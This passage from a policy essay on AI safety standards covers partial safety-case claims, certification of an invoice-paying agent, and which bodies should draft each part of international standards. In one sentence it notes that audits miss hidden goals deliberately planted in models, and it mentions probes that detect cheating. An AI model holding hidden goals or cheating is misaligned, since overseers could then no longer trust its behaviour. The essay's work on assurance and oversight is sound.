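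Under the interpretability part, the developer could state detection and false-alarm rates for a probe that looks for a specified type of cheating. The assessor would test the probe on new examples and retest it when the model changes. The developer would not be allowed to claim that the model has no hidden goals, because current audits miss too many of the hidden goals planted deliberately as a test.

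The developer's safety case might therefore contain these statements about an agent that pays invoices:

- The agent cannot spend more than £500 a day or pay an account that is not on an approved list.
- On invoices from the stated source, it proposes a wrong payment at most once in 1,000 cases, with 95 per cent confidence.
- The developer makes no claim about invoices that someone has designed to deceive it.

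An assessor could certify the agent for this use if losses of up to £500 a day are tolerable. The certificate would not cover the same model when it gives medical advice. A general-purpose model could therefore be part of many certified products without being certified itself.

Most research that aims for safety by design either avoids neural networks or departs significantly from how companies train the most advanced models, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). A standard that demanded full guarantees would therefore require technology that most applicants don't have. Some developers may prefer to change the model to meet such a standard. The partial claim is less ambitious, but an assessor can check it today.

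### Who could write each part

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* judges standards bodies by responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. AI safety institutes are government bodies with technical staff who study and test advanced AI. The paper considers three ways for them to help write international standards:

- Institutes in a group of like-minded countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and members of the EU, could write standards together. This would be quick and expert, but other countries might not accept the result.
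- The US and China could negotiate standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. Other countries might join them. The main obstacle is political suspicion.
- Institutes could advise the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, which had 39 participating countries in 2024. This has the most legitimacy, but the process is slow and many national delegations lack deep technical knowledge of AI.

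The ISO/IEC subcommittee is best suited to write the part on proved bounds because it has already written a standard on formal methods for neural networks, and common file formats and definitions benefit from the wide participation it offers. Experts from the institutes and the verification contest could supply the technical knowledge that national delegations lack.

For safe generalisation, the subcommittee could write the general method, but sector bodies should define the conditions and limits. Aviation already has a suitable group in EUROCAE's WG 114, which lists a draft standard on machine learning in aircraft systems, ED-324, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. For general-purpose models, the group of like-minded countries is a better fit, since the 2024 paper describes it as well suited to agreeing safety thresholds.

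The paper gives shared methods for interpretability as an example of work for the ISO/IEC subcommittee. This seems a poor match for now because, according to the paper, the subject needs more science and the ISO/IEC process responds slowly. The institutes could publish guidance and update it every few months, then submit it to ISO/IEC once the methods settle. They don't depend on selling standards, so they could also make the guidance free, whereas most ISO and IEC standards have to be bought.

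This plan would need more staff and, in most countries, a wider mandate. In 2024 the US institute was unusual in having an official role in standards. The paper also warns that companies can gain too much influence over standards when national delegations depend on them for expertise. Companies will have to take part, because they know the systems best, but they should not set the pass marks for their own products.

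Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice as well as a technical one, so a regulator should set the limits in the umbrella part, and a standards body can write the rules for presenting the safety case. The umbrella part and a shared vocabulary should come first. Otherwise the committees may define the same words differently, as the two robustness parts of ISO/IEC 24029 already do with "stability".
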